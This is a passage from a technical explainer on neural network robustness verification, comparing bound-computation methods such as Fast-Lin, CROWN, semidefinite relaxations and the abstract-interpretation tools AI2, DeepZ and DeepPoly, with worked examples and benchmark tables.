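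In the running example, if both neurons have the same dual variable p, the terms with x1 and x2 cancel, and each neuron contributes the largest value of ReLU(z) − p·z for z between −4 and 4.

| Price p | Contribution of each neuron | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| ¼ | 3 | −6 |
| ½ | 2 | −4 |

With all multipliers set to zero, the method gives the same bound as interval arithmetic, and with the best multipliers it gives the exact minimum. One can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. In this example, the bound at p = ¼ is too loose to prove y > −5.

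For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the optimal dual variables give the same bound as Planet's linear program. This bound can be tighter than the one from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes, but computing it takes many steps instead of one pass. The method's main advantage is that it also covers smooth activations such as the sigmoid. On such networks, with up to 300 seconds per problem, its bounds nearly matched the results of the best attacks when each pixel could change by at most 2 out of 255.

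The method does not require special training, but its bounds can be loose. For an MNIST network trained on attacks, it gave a provable upper bound of 15.41% on the error, while Tjeng and colleagues found an exact error of 9.74%. Dvijotham's group soon used the same dual bound for training, in *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018).

### Semidefinite relaxations

At about the same time as Wong and Kolter, Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford developed a different bound, based on limiting how fast the output can change. In the running example, the slope of y with respect to either input is −1 when only a is active and 1 when only b is active. Moving both inputs by up to 2 from (0, 0) therefore changes y by at most 2 + 2 = 4, so y ≥ −4.

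For a larger network with one hidden layer, finding the steepest slope means maximizing a sum of products of unknowns, which resembles a known NP-hard problem. Raghunathan and colleagues relaxed it to a semidefinite program, which replaces products of numbers with dot products of vectors. The dual of this program reduces to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is fast enough to do during training. They trained an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons to an ordinary error of 4.2% and a provable error of 35% at ε = 0.1. The method could not handle deeper networks, which probably explains much of the gap between this 35% and Wong and Kolter's 5.82%.

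*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a second relaxation, which works for any number of layers. It describes a ReLU with input x and output z exactly, by the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0, and again replaces the products with dot products. This is looser than the triangle for a single neuron, but it has the advantage of treating neurons jointly. In the paper's example, the largest value of ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is 2ε when both inputs lie between −ε and ε. The triangles give an upper bound of 3ε, and the semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41ε.

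They compared the bounds on three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The first row shows how often an attack succeeded, and the other rows show the share of 1,000 test images left without a proof.

| | Trained on the slope bound | Trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
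| Slope bound | 35% | 93% | – |

The slope bound and the linear program each work only on the network trained for it. The new relaxation works on all three networks and improves on the bounds used in training. The 100% may make the linear program look somewhat worse than it is, because on that four-layer network it used pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic instead of Wong and Kolter's tighter ones.

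The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5, so neither could be solved at every training step. Still, on the first of these networks, the relaxation did better than the exact verifier MIPVerify. That network had slowed MIPVerify most, and with a limit of 20 minutes per image, MIPVerify could only show that the error was at most 30.81%.

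## How do Fast-Lin and CROWN compute bounds without a solver?

Fast-Lin and CROWN, both from 2018, bound a network's output by substitution. They enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, replace the ReLU with these lines in the formula for the output, and work backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear formula, whose smallest value over a box of inputs can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Wong and Kolter had reached nearly the same computation a few months earlier through linear programming duality. Deriving it by substitution is simpler, and CROWN extends the method to other bounding lines and other activation functions.

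Both tools search for a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. They choose a distance ε and compute a lower bound on the original label's lead over another label for all inputs within ε. If the bound is positive, no change within ε can make the other label win, so they try a larger ε. Otherwise they try a smaller one. The largest ε found with a positive bound is the certified distance. Attacks give an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion.

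### Two parallel lines

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) enclose an unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines as Neurify, both with slope u/(u − l). For a lower bound on the output, they use the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative, as in the dual network.

Let W_k and b_k be the weights and biases of layer k in a network with m layers. Let D_k be a diagonal matrix with one entry for each neuron in layer k: 1 if the neuron is active, 0 if it is inactive and u/(u − l) if it is unstable. The coefficients then follow from a recursion that starts at the output:

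A_(m−1) = W_m · D_(m−1)

A_(k−1) = A_k · W_k · D_(k−1), where D_0 is the identity matrix

For an original input x_0, the lower bound on the output is:

A_0·x_0 + b_m + Σ A_k·(b_k − h_k) − ε·‖A_0‖

The sum runs over the hidden layers. The vector h_k contains l for each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient in A_k, and 0 for every other neuron. It accounts for the vertical gap between the upper and lower lines. For an upper bound, h_k contains l where the coefficient is positive, and the last term has a plus sign. Both bounds use the same coefficients because the two lines have the same slope, so one backward pass gives both.

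The last term is the most that a change of size ε can lower the linear formula. It depends on how the change is measured, and ‖A_0‖ is called the dual norm of that measure. Under the ℓ∞ distance, every input can move by ε in its worst direction, so ‖A_0‖ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Under the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all inputs, the worst change puts all of ε on one input, so ‖A_0‖ is the largest absolute value of any coefficient. Under the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), ‖A_0‖ is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector.

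In the running example, x_0 is (0, 0), ε is 2 and both ReLUs have bounds −4 and 4, so both entries of D_1 are ½.

- W_2 = (−1, −1), so A_1 = (−½, −½)
- W_1 has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so A_0 = (−½ + ½, −½ + ½) = (0, 0)
- Both coefficients in A_1 are negative, so h_1 = (−4, −4), and the sum is −½·4 − ½·4 = −4
- The lower bound is 0 + 0 − 4 − 2·0 = −4

For the upper bound, h_1 is zero and the result is 0. The dual network gave the same range, [−4, 0].

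The recursion needs pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron, which Fast-Lin computes layer by layer, as Wong and Kolter did. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. Running the network on one input takes about mn² multiplications, so computing all the bounds takes roughly as much work as running it once per neuron.

Working backwards also gives tighter bounds than working forwards. ReluVal and Neurify carry their formulas from the inputs towards the output, so they must replace a neuron by its lines before taking into account how later layers use it. Suppose a = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and two later neurons are p = a + 1 and q = a + 2. The difference p − q is always −1. A forward calculation gives p ≤ x/2 + 3/2 and q ≥ x/2 + 2, which only shows that p − q ≤ −½. In a backward calculation, the coefficient of a is 1 − 1 = 0, so a cancels before any line replaces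 it and the bound is exactly −1.

### Why the dual network gives the same bounds

Each step of Fast-Lin matches a step in Wong and Kolter's dual network. Multiplying by D_k scales an unstable neuron's coefficient by u/(u − l), the vector h_k supplies the same constants, and the dual norm for ℓ∞ is the same sum of absolute values. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines to save computation, and they describe the match as a coincidence.

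The match follows from duality, because each substitution also multiplies constraints by suitable numbers and adds them. The upper line is one of the triangle's three constraints. The lower line, y ≥ αx, is the sum of the other two, with y ≥ x multiplied by α and y ≥ 0 multiplied by 1 − α. Any α between 0 and 1 gives feasible multipliers, so no choice of lines can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the same pre-activation bounds.

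Several groups found the idea separately. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) cites seven papers with similar algorithms, some of which work on the network directly and some on the dual. One of them, DeepPoly, came from program analysis.

### Fast-Lin against linear programming

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with linear programs that they solved exactly with Gurobi. They used MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and ran everything on a single processor thread. The table shows averages over 100 test images under the ℓ∞ distance, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image.

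| Layers | Certified by Fast-Lin | Certified by linear program | Found by attack | Fast-Lin time | Linear program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 156 milliseconds | 20.8 seconds |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 1.12 seconds | 52.7 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0082 | – | 0.130 | 2.25 seconds | – |

On the two-layer network, Fast-Lin was 133 times faster than the linear program, and its certified distance was 8.9% lower. On the three-layer network, it was 47 times faster and its distance was 8.7% lower. With four layers, the linear program was too slow to use. The speed advantage was larger under the ℓ2 distance, which adds a quadratic constraint to the linear program. On two layers, Fast-Lin took 128 milliseconds and the linear program took 195 seconds, while Fast-Lin's certified distance was 15.8% lower.

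These figures understate what linear programming can achieve, because the linear program took its hidden-layer bounds from Fast-Lin and improved only the final step. Weng and colleagues could solve a linear program for every neuron only on toy networks with 20 neurons per layer. On the three-layer toy network, the average ℓ∞ distances were:

- Fast-Lin: 0.0229
- one linear program at the output: 0.0241
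- linear programs for every neuron: 0.0246
- exact minimum distortion, from Reluplex: 0.0682

Fast-Lin's bound was thus only 7% below the best bound the triangles allow, but that best bound was nearly two thirds below the true distance. Most of the looseness came from relaxing each ReLU separately, so solving the linear programs exactly would not have removed it. Reluplex found the true distance, but Weng and colleagues report that it took over 10,000 times as long as Fast-Lin.

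On larger networks nobody knew the exact distance. For the four-layer network, the attack's distance was 16 times the certified one, and the exact distance could be anywhere between the two. Weng and colleagues also prove that, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the exact ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. The theorem covers only the worst case and the ℓ1 distance, so it does not explain the gaps in the table.

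For ℓ1, a companion method, Fast-Lip, sometimes certified larger distances than Fast-Lin. It bounds how steeply the label's lead can change by computing a range for each entry of the gradient, much as ReluVal does to choose which input interval to halve. On the two-layer network, Fast-Lip certified an ℓ1 distance of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for the linear program. But its bounds loosened quickly with depth. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it certified an ℓ∞ distance of 0.00008, compared with 0.00134 for Fast-Lin.

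Training affected the certified distance more than the choice of method did. When Weng and colleagues trained a three-layer MNIST network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3, Fast-Lin's average certified distance rose from 0.022 to 0.173, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. Part of that rise may come from a tighter bound on the new network rather than greater robustness, because the certified distance depends on both.

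### Separate slopes in CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, kept Fast-Lin's upper line but let the lower line have a different slope. Their method, CROWN, encloses an unstable ReLU as follows:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2. The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), is between these values and gives an area of u·|l|/2.

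The smaller area does not always give a better bound, as two single neurons show.

| Pre-activation bounds | Fast-Lin's slope | CROWN's slope | Area, Fast-Lin | Area, CROWN | Lowest point, Fast-Lin | Lowest point, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = −3, u = 1 | ¼ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| l = −1, u = 3 | ¾ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

The true minimum of a ReLU over either range is 0. CROWN's bound equals this minimum for the first neuron, but for the second it is worse than Fast-Lin's, even though the area is a third as large. The adaptive rule is therefore a heuristic. It makes the line fit well on average over the range, but the final bound depends on the worst point.

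Both neurons occur together in the running example if x1 and x2 range from −0.5 to 1.5 instead of −2 to 2. Then a_in lies between −1 and 3, and b_in between −3 and 1. An upper bound on y = −a − b needs the lower lines:

- Fast-Lin: a + b ≥ ¾·a_in + ¼·b_in = ½·a_in ≥ −0.5, so y ≤ 0.5
- CROWN: a + b ≥ a_in + 0 ≥ −1, so y ≤ 1

The true maximum is 0, and a slope of 0 for both neurons would have given this bound. CROWN's formula is exact at the other end of the range, where a_in = 3, but y does not reach its maximum there. The lower bound on y uses only the upper lines, so both methods give the same lower bound, −3, which is exact. On the original square, u equals |l| for both neurons, and CROWN gives the same range as Fast-Lin, [−4, 0].

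Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a verifier can also search for the slopes that give the best final bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) later did this by optimization.

With separate slopes, the coefficients for the upper and lower bounds are no longer the same, so CROWN has to compute two sets of them. Zhang and colleagues write that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but in their main comparison it takes 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

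### Sigmoid and tanh

Substitution works for any activation function that lies between two known lines, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to go beyond the ReLU. The sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves that bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. CROWN chooses their lines according to where the pre-activation bounds lie:

- If both bounds are positive, the lower line joins the two ends of the curve, and the upper line is a tangent at a point between them.
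- If both bounds are negative, the upper line joins the ends and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the bounds lie on both sides of zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches it to the left of zero. If the touching point would fall outside the range, the line joins the two ends instead.

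CROWN finds the touching point by binary search because no formula gives it. For tanh between −1 and 1, the upper line touches the curve near x = 0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82. The lower line has the same slope by symmetry, and the two lines are 0.11 apart vertically. Pulina and Tacchella's method needed very small boxes to follow such a curve this closely.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with six layers of 2,048 neurons. Computing the bounds took 60 seconds per image for tanh and 49 for ReLU. The average certified ℓ∞ distance was 0.00055 for tanh and 0.00114 for ReLU. The smaller distance for tanh does not show that tanh networks are less robust, since their bounds may be looser.

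The CROWN paper also tried quadratic curves in place of some of the lines. On small two-layer networks, this certified larger distances than Fast-Lin, but the final step requires an iterative search instead of a closed formula.

### How much CROWN gained

For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues used the same trained networks, test images and target labels as the Fast-Lin experiments, so the two papers' results are directly comparable. The table shows average certified ℓ∞ distances.

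| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 26%", which they measured on the seven-layer network for all three distance measures. When the target was the least likely label, the gain on a six-layer network reached 28%. All these networks were fully connected and trained in the ordinary way, so the figures may not hold for convolutional or robustly trained networks.

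The gain grows with depth, at least among the three MNIST networks, which have the same width. This is probably because CROWN uses its lines to bound the hidden neurons as well as the outputs. Tighter bounds in one layer bring the lines closer together in the next, so small improvements accumulate.

The linear programming results support this explanation. CROWN's certified distance was 1% below the linear program's on the two-layer network but 6% above it on the three-layer network (0.0258 against 0.0243). A linear program is at least as tight as any choice of lines when both use the same pre-activation bounds, but here the linear program used Fast-Lin's hidden-layer bounds and CROWN used its own. On the three-layer network, CROWN's better hidden-layer bounds therefore increased the certified distance more than an exact solution at the output did, and they took far less time to compute.

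CROWN still left a wide gap between its certified distance and the attack's distance. On the seven-layer network, the attack's distance was 13 times CROWN's certified distance, compared with 16 times Fast-Lin's.

### Convolutions and other architectures

The first versions of Fast-Lin and CROWN handled only fully connected layers. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, is equivalent to a fully connected layer whose weight matrix is mostly zeros. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) avoided using this matrix in *CNN-Cert* by showing that the linear bounds on a convolutional network are themselves convolutions. Their program was up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin and up to 11 times faster than CROWN, with similar or better bounds.

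CNN-Cert also gives linear bounds for max pooling, so the verifier does not have to rewrite it as ReLUs. It has rules for other common building blocks too. A residual block has a shortcut connection that adds the block's input to its output, so its rule adds the identity matrix to the coefficients. Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases of this framework.

Every new architecture still needed its own derivation of the bounds, and by 2020 researchers had published separate versions for recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers. Xu and colleagues replaced these with a general procedure and released it as a library called auto_LiRPA. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", their name for this family of methods. The library has one rule for each basic operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and combines the rules automatically for a given network,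 the same way that training software computes gradients.

The procedure starts at the output and passes coefficients back to earlier operations. When several later operations use the same result, it adds the coefficients from all of them before going further back, so opposite effects can cancel, as they did for p and q above. The rules do not depend on which quantities vary, so the same procedure can bound the effect of changing a network's weights or of replacing words in a sentence with synonyms.

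Xu and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to train on the bounds for tasks with many classes. They bound the training loss, which is a single number, instead of a score for each class. This let them train networks on Tiny ImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet, image datasets with too many classes for earlier methods of this kind.

The auto_LiRPA documentation still lists CROWN's backward pass first among the supported algorithms, followed by versions that optimize the slopes or add case splits. Researchers also still build on CROWN. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains this family of methods with a worked CROWN example and describes CROWN as state of the art.

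## How did program analysis arrive at nearly the same bounds?

A neural network is a fairly simple computer program, since it contains no loops. Abstract interpretation, a theory for proving facts about every possible run of a program at once, goes back to work by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in 1977. In 2018 and 2019, a group at ETH Zurich applied it to neural networks in a series of tools. AI2 used general methods from program analysis, DeepZ added a rule designed for the ReLU, and DeepPoly computed almost exactly the same bounds as CROWN for ReLU networks.

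### Shapes that stand for sets

The exact set of values that a layer can produce is usually too complicated to compute. Abstract interpretation replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it. A family of such shapes is called an abstract domain. For each step of the program, a rule called an abstract transformer takes a shape containing every possible value before the step and returns one containing every possible value after it. The final shape contains every possible output, so any property that holds throughout the shape holds for the program. The shape may also contain points that the program cannot output, so a failed check does not prove that the program violates the property.

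Three domains matter here:

- A box gives each variable its own range, as interval arithmetic does.
- A zonotope writes each variable as a central value plus multiples of "noise symbols", which vary between −1 and 1. Several variables can share a noise symbol, and this records how they depend on one another.
- A polyhedron is any region described by linear constraints.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares the three on four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The program computes 2x1 − x2, and the task is to prove that the result is never below −2. The actual results are −1, 1, −1 and 2. In the table, e1, e2 and e3 are noise symbols.

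| Domain | Shape around the four points | Whole-number points inside | Range of 2x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 | 9 | [−3, 3] |
| Zonotope | x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3 | 7 | [−2, 2] |
| Polyhedron | x2 ≤ 2x1 + 1, x2 ≤ 4 − x1, x2 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ x1 | 5 | [−1, 2] |

The box is too coarse for the proof. The zonotope succeeds because x1 and x2 share e1, which partly cancels in the subtraction. The polyhedron gives the exact range, but polyhedra are too slow for networks. Gehr and colleagues found that analysis with polyhedra took several days even on their smallest networks.

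### AI2 and its borrowed domains

Zonotopes pass through a linear layer exactly, because the layer only multiplies and adds their coefficients. For the ReLU, AI2 uses two standard operations from program analysis. A "meet" intersects a shape with a linear condition, and a "join" finds one shape that contains two others. For each neuron in turn, AI2 splits the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is at least zero and a part where it is negative, sets the neuron to zero in the negative part, and joins the two parts. Max pooling works the same way, with one case for each input that could be the largest.

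Both operations lose precision, since half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope. AI2 can reduce the loss by keeping up to a fixed number of zonotopes, such as 64, before joining any. This amounts to case splitting with a limit on the number of cases.

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on images that an attacker can brighten. Any pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ may take any value up to 1, and the other pixels stay fixed. They tested 60 properties per network, combining ten images with six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085. These properties are easier to verify than the usual robustness properties because most pixels in a handwritten digit are dark and so stay fixed. In one example, only 84 of the 784 pixels could vary.

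AI2 finished within an hour on the largest network, a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with about 53,000 neurons. On a smaller convolutional MNIST network, it took at most a minute and a half. AI2 proved 80% of the properties on the MNIST network using zonotopes, at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, but it proved none of them using boxes.

In the comparison with Reluplex, both tools had one hour per property on fully connected MNIST networks. They proved roughly the same properties on networks of up to 600 neurons. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. With nine such layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. Without a time limit, Reluplex often needed more than a day for properties that AI2 had proved. But Reluplex found counterexamples to some properties of the largest network, which AI2 cannot do.

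AI2's success on the nine-layer network depended mostly on the choice of abstract domain. It proved 11 properties with boxes and 43 with a single zonotope, and allowing 64 zonotopes added little.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist attacks. They considered only changes in the direction in which a common attack moves the image. The average distance AI2 could certify in this direction was 0.026 for the original network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two of the defences, and 0.209 for the third, training on projected gradient descent attacks.

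### A ReLU rule for zonotopes

AI2's meets and joins were slow as well as imprecise. In DeepZ, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced them with a formula. For an unstable ReLU with input x and pre-activation bounds l and u, the output becomes

y = λx + μ + μ·e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l))

Here e is a new noise symbol for the error made at this neuron. As e runs from −1 to 1, y moves between the same two parallel lines that Fast-Lin and Neurify use.

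DeepZ chooses the slope λ to minimize the area of the parallelogram formed by the two lines and the vertical sides at l and u. For slopes up to u/(u − l), the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes, it is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l).

In the running example, both ReLUs have bounds −4 and 4, so λ is ½ and μ is 1. With x1 = 2·e1 and x2 = 2·e2, DeepZ computes:

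- a = ½·(2·e1 + 2·e2) + 1 + e3 = e1 + e2 + 1 + e3
- b = ½·(−2·e1 − 2·e2) + 1 + e4 = −e1 − e2 + 1 + e4
- y = −a − b = −2 − e3 − e4

The output therefore lies in [−4, 0], which is exact and proves the property.

DeepZ works forwards from the inputs, as Neurify does, but avoids Neurify's loss of precision. If two later neurons compute a + 1 and a + 2, both formulas contain the noise symbol for the error in a, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the symbol and leaves exactly −1. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ and Fast-Lin have the same precision, and that DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster on a network with 610 neurons.

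DeepZ adds a noise symbol for every unstable neuron, so it slows down as ε grows, but it can still handle large networks. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 neurons, it proved 97% of the test properties at ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds. The network had been trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training that uses zonotope bounds. Zonotopes are still in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also adds one noise symbol per unstable ReLU.

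### What DeepPoly stores

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so the lines below and above a ReLU must be parallel. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, removes this restriction by using a limited kind of polyhedron. For each neuron it stores four things:

- a lower bound written as a linear formula in earlier neurons
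- an upper bound of the same kind
- a number l that the value never goes below
- a number u that the value never exceeds

DeepPoly treats the weighted sum entering a ReLU and the ReLU itself as separate neurons. For a weighted sum, both formulas are the sum itself. For an unstable ReLU, the upper formula is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and DeepPoly, like CROWN, keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area. If the areas are equal, DeepPoly keeps y ≥ 0. For l = −3 and u = 1, the area is 2 with y ≥ 0 and 6 with y ≥ x. For the same neuron, DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of 3 and the full triangle has an area of 1.5.

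Keeping both lower sides would be more precise, but the number of formulas would grow exponentially. A weighted sum of p ReLUs with positive weights would have 2ᵖ possible lower formulas, because each ReLU has two lower sides to choose from.

Like Fast-Lin and CROWN, DeepPoly finds l and u by back-substitution, replacing neurons with their formulas until only the inputs remain. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, bounding one neuron takes time proportional to L·n². The neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so DeepPoly can process them in parallel. It can also stop substituting at an earlier layer and use the numbers stored there, which is faster but less precise.

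### Two overlapping outputs

The DeepPoly paper works through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

- x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1
- c = ReLU(x1 + x2) and d = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- g = ReLU(c + d) and h = ReLU(c − d)
- y1 = g + h + 1 and y2 = h
- to prove: y1 > y2 for all allowed inputs

The values entering c and d both range from −2 to 2. The two possible areas are equal, so DeepPoly chooses zero as the lower formula:

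0 ≤ c ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

0 ≤ d ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

The value entering g is c + d. Adding these formulas gives 0 ≤ c + d ≤ x1 + 2, and x1 + 2 is at most 3, whereas interval arithmetic would have given an upper bound of 4. Since c + d is never negative, g is stable and equals c + d. The value entering h, c − d, lies between −2 and 2, so h is unstable and 0 ≤ h ≤ (c − d)/2 + 1.

The lower bound on y1 is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Its upper bound takes two substitutions:

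y1 ≤ (c + d) + (c − d)/2 + 2 = 1.5c + 0.5d + 2 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5

DeepPoly likewise finds that y2 lies between 0 and 2. This range overlaps y1's range of [1, 5.5], so the ranges don't show which output is larger. Subtracting them gives only y1 − y2 ≥ 1 − 2 = −1.

DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes again:

y1 − y2 = g + h + 1 − h = g + 1 = c + d + 1

The neuron h cancels before DeepPoly has to replace it with a bound. Since c + d lies between 0 and 3, the difference lies between 1 and 4, which proves that y1 is always larger.

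The lower bound of 1 is exact, but the true maximum of the difference is 3, because c + d never exceeds 2.

### How much DeepPoly could prove

Singh and colleagues first compared DeepPoly with AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with 610 neurons, running each tool on a single thread. For six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03, DeepPoly was the fastest and most precise. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of the properties, and AI2 was the slowest and least precise.

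Their other experiments compared only DeepZ and DeepPoly, both running in parallel. They took the first 100 test images and left out those the network misclassified. The table shows the share of the remaining images for which each tool proved robustness.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | ordinary | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
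| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | ordinary | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, fully connected, sigmoid | 3,010 | on attacks | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh | 3,010 | on attacks | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | DiffAI | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

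DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ was much smaller on the networks trained with DiffAI, and at ε = 0.2 DeepZ proved slightly more. DiffAI trains networks on zonotope bounds, which may favour DeepZ.

DeepPoly and DeepZ differed most on the sigmoid and tanh networks. When a neuron's bounds lie on both sides of zero, DeepPoly uses the same two parallel lines as DeepZ. When both bounds have the same sign, it replaces one of these lines with the line joining the ends of the curve, which fits more closely. The improvement must start with neurons of the second kind and can then build up from layer to layer.

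DeepPoly was up to seven times faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks but slower on convolutional ones. On the MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, DeepPoly took 50 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, while DeepZ took 5. DeepZ makes better use of the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others.

### Proving robustness to rotation

Singh and colleagues also proved robustness to rotation, and they describe their proof as the first for rotations that use interpolation. When a program rotates an image, the new pixels don't line up with the old ones, so it interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. The set of all rotated versions of an image is therefore not a box, and a single box around it would also contain many images that are not rotations.

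They proved that the MNIST network with 610 neurons recognizes one particular image of a 3 at any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the 110 degrees into 220 ranges of half a degree, and divide each of these into 300 smaller ranges.
2. Apply interval arithmetic to the rotation program for each small range, and enclose the 300 results in one box.
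3. Run DeepPoly on each of the 220 boxes.

The first two steps took about two and a half minutes and the third took five and a half. A single box for the whole range was too coarse, even when computed from 10,000 small ranges. Using 220 boxes without the finer division also failed. The experiment covers only one image, but it shows how a verifier for boxes can handle other kinds of change if another program first encloses them in boxes.

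### DeepPoly and CROWN, line by line

CROWN appeared in November 2018 and DeepPoly in January 2019. The DeepPoly paper compares its method with Fast-Lin but does not cite CROWN.

| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Upper line of an unstable ReLU | upper side of the triangle | upper side of the triangle |
| Lower line | slope 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area | slope 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area |
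| Lower line if the areas are equal | slope 1 | slope 0 |
| Substitution | back to the inputs, as matrix products | back to the inputs, neuron by neuron |
| Sigmoid and tanh | tangents found by search | lines through the ends of the curve |
| Allowed inputs | all points within a distance ε, for several measures of distance | a box |
| Main question | how far can this image change safely? | does the property hold for this region? |
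| Guarantee | for exact arithmetic | for floating-point arithmetic too |

For ReLU networks, DeepPoly and CROWN differ only when u equals −l. This hardly ever occurs in a trained network, but it occurs three times in DeepPoly's example. With CROWN's rule, the lower formulas for c and d are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Their sum, 2·x1, can be as low as −2, so the lower bound on y1 − y2 falls from 1 to −1 and the proof fails. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives a bound of 0.25, which is just enough for the proof. In other networks, CROWN's rule can give the better bound.

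The methods differ more on smooth activations. For tanh between −1 and 1, CROWN's two lines are 0.11 apart. DeepPoly draws a line through each end of the curve, using the curve's slope there (0.42), and these lines are 0.68 apart. They need no search and stay within the true output range of ±0.76, while CROWN's upper line reaches 0.87 at x = 1. But DeepPoly's wider gap lets in more error when later layers combine several neurons.

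The two groups had different aims because they came from different fields. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure robustness. The ETH group worked in the tradition of program verification, where a tool tries to prove a given specification, so they fixed the perturbation size ε and counted the inputs for which they could prove robustness. The same tradition explains why DeepPoly rounds its bounds outwards to allow for errors in computer arithmetic.

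### Relaxing several neurons together

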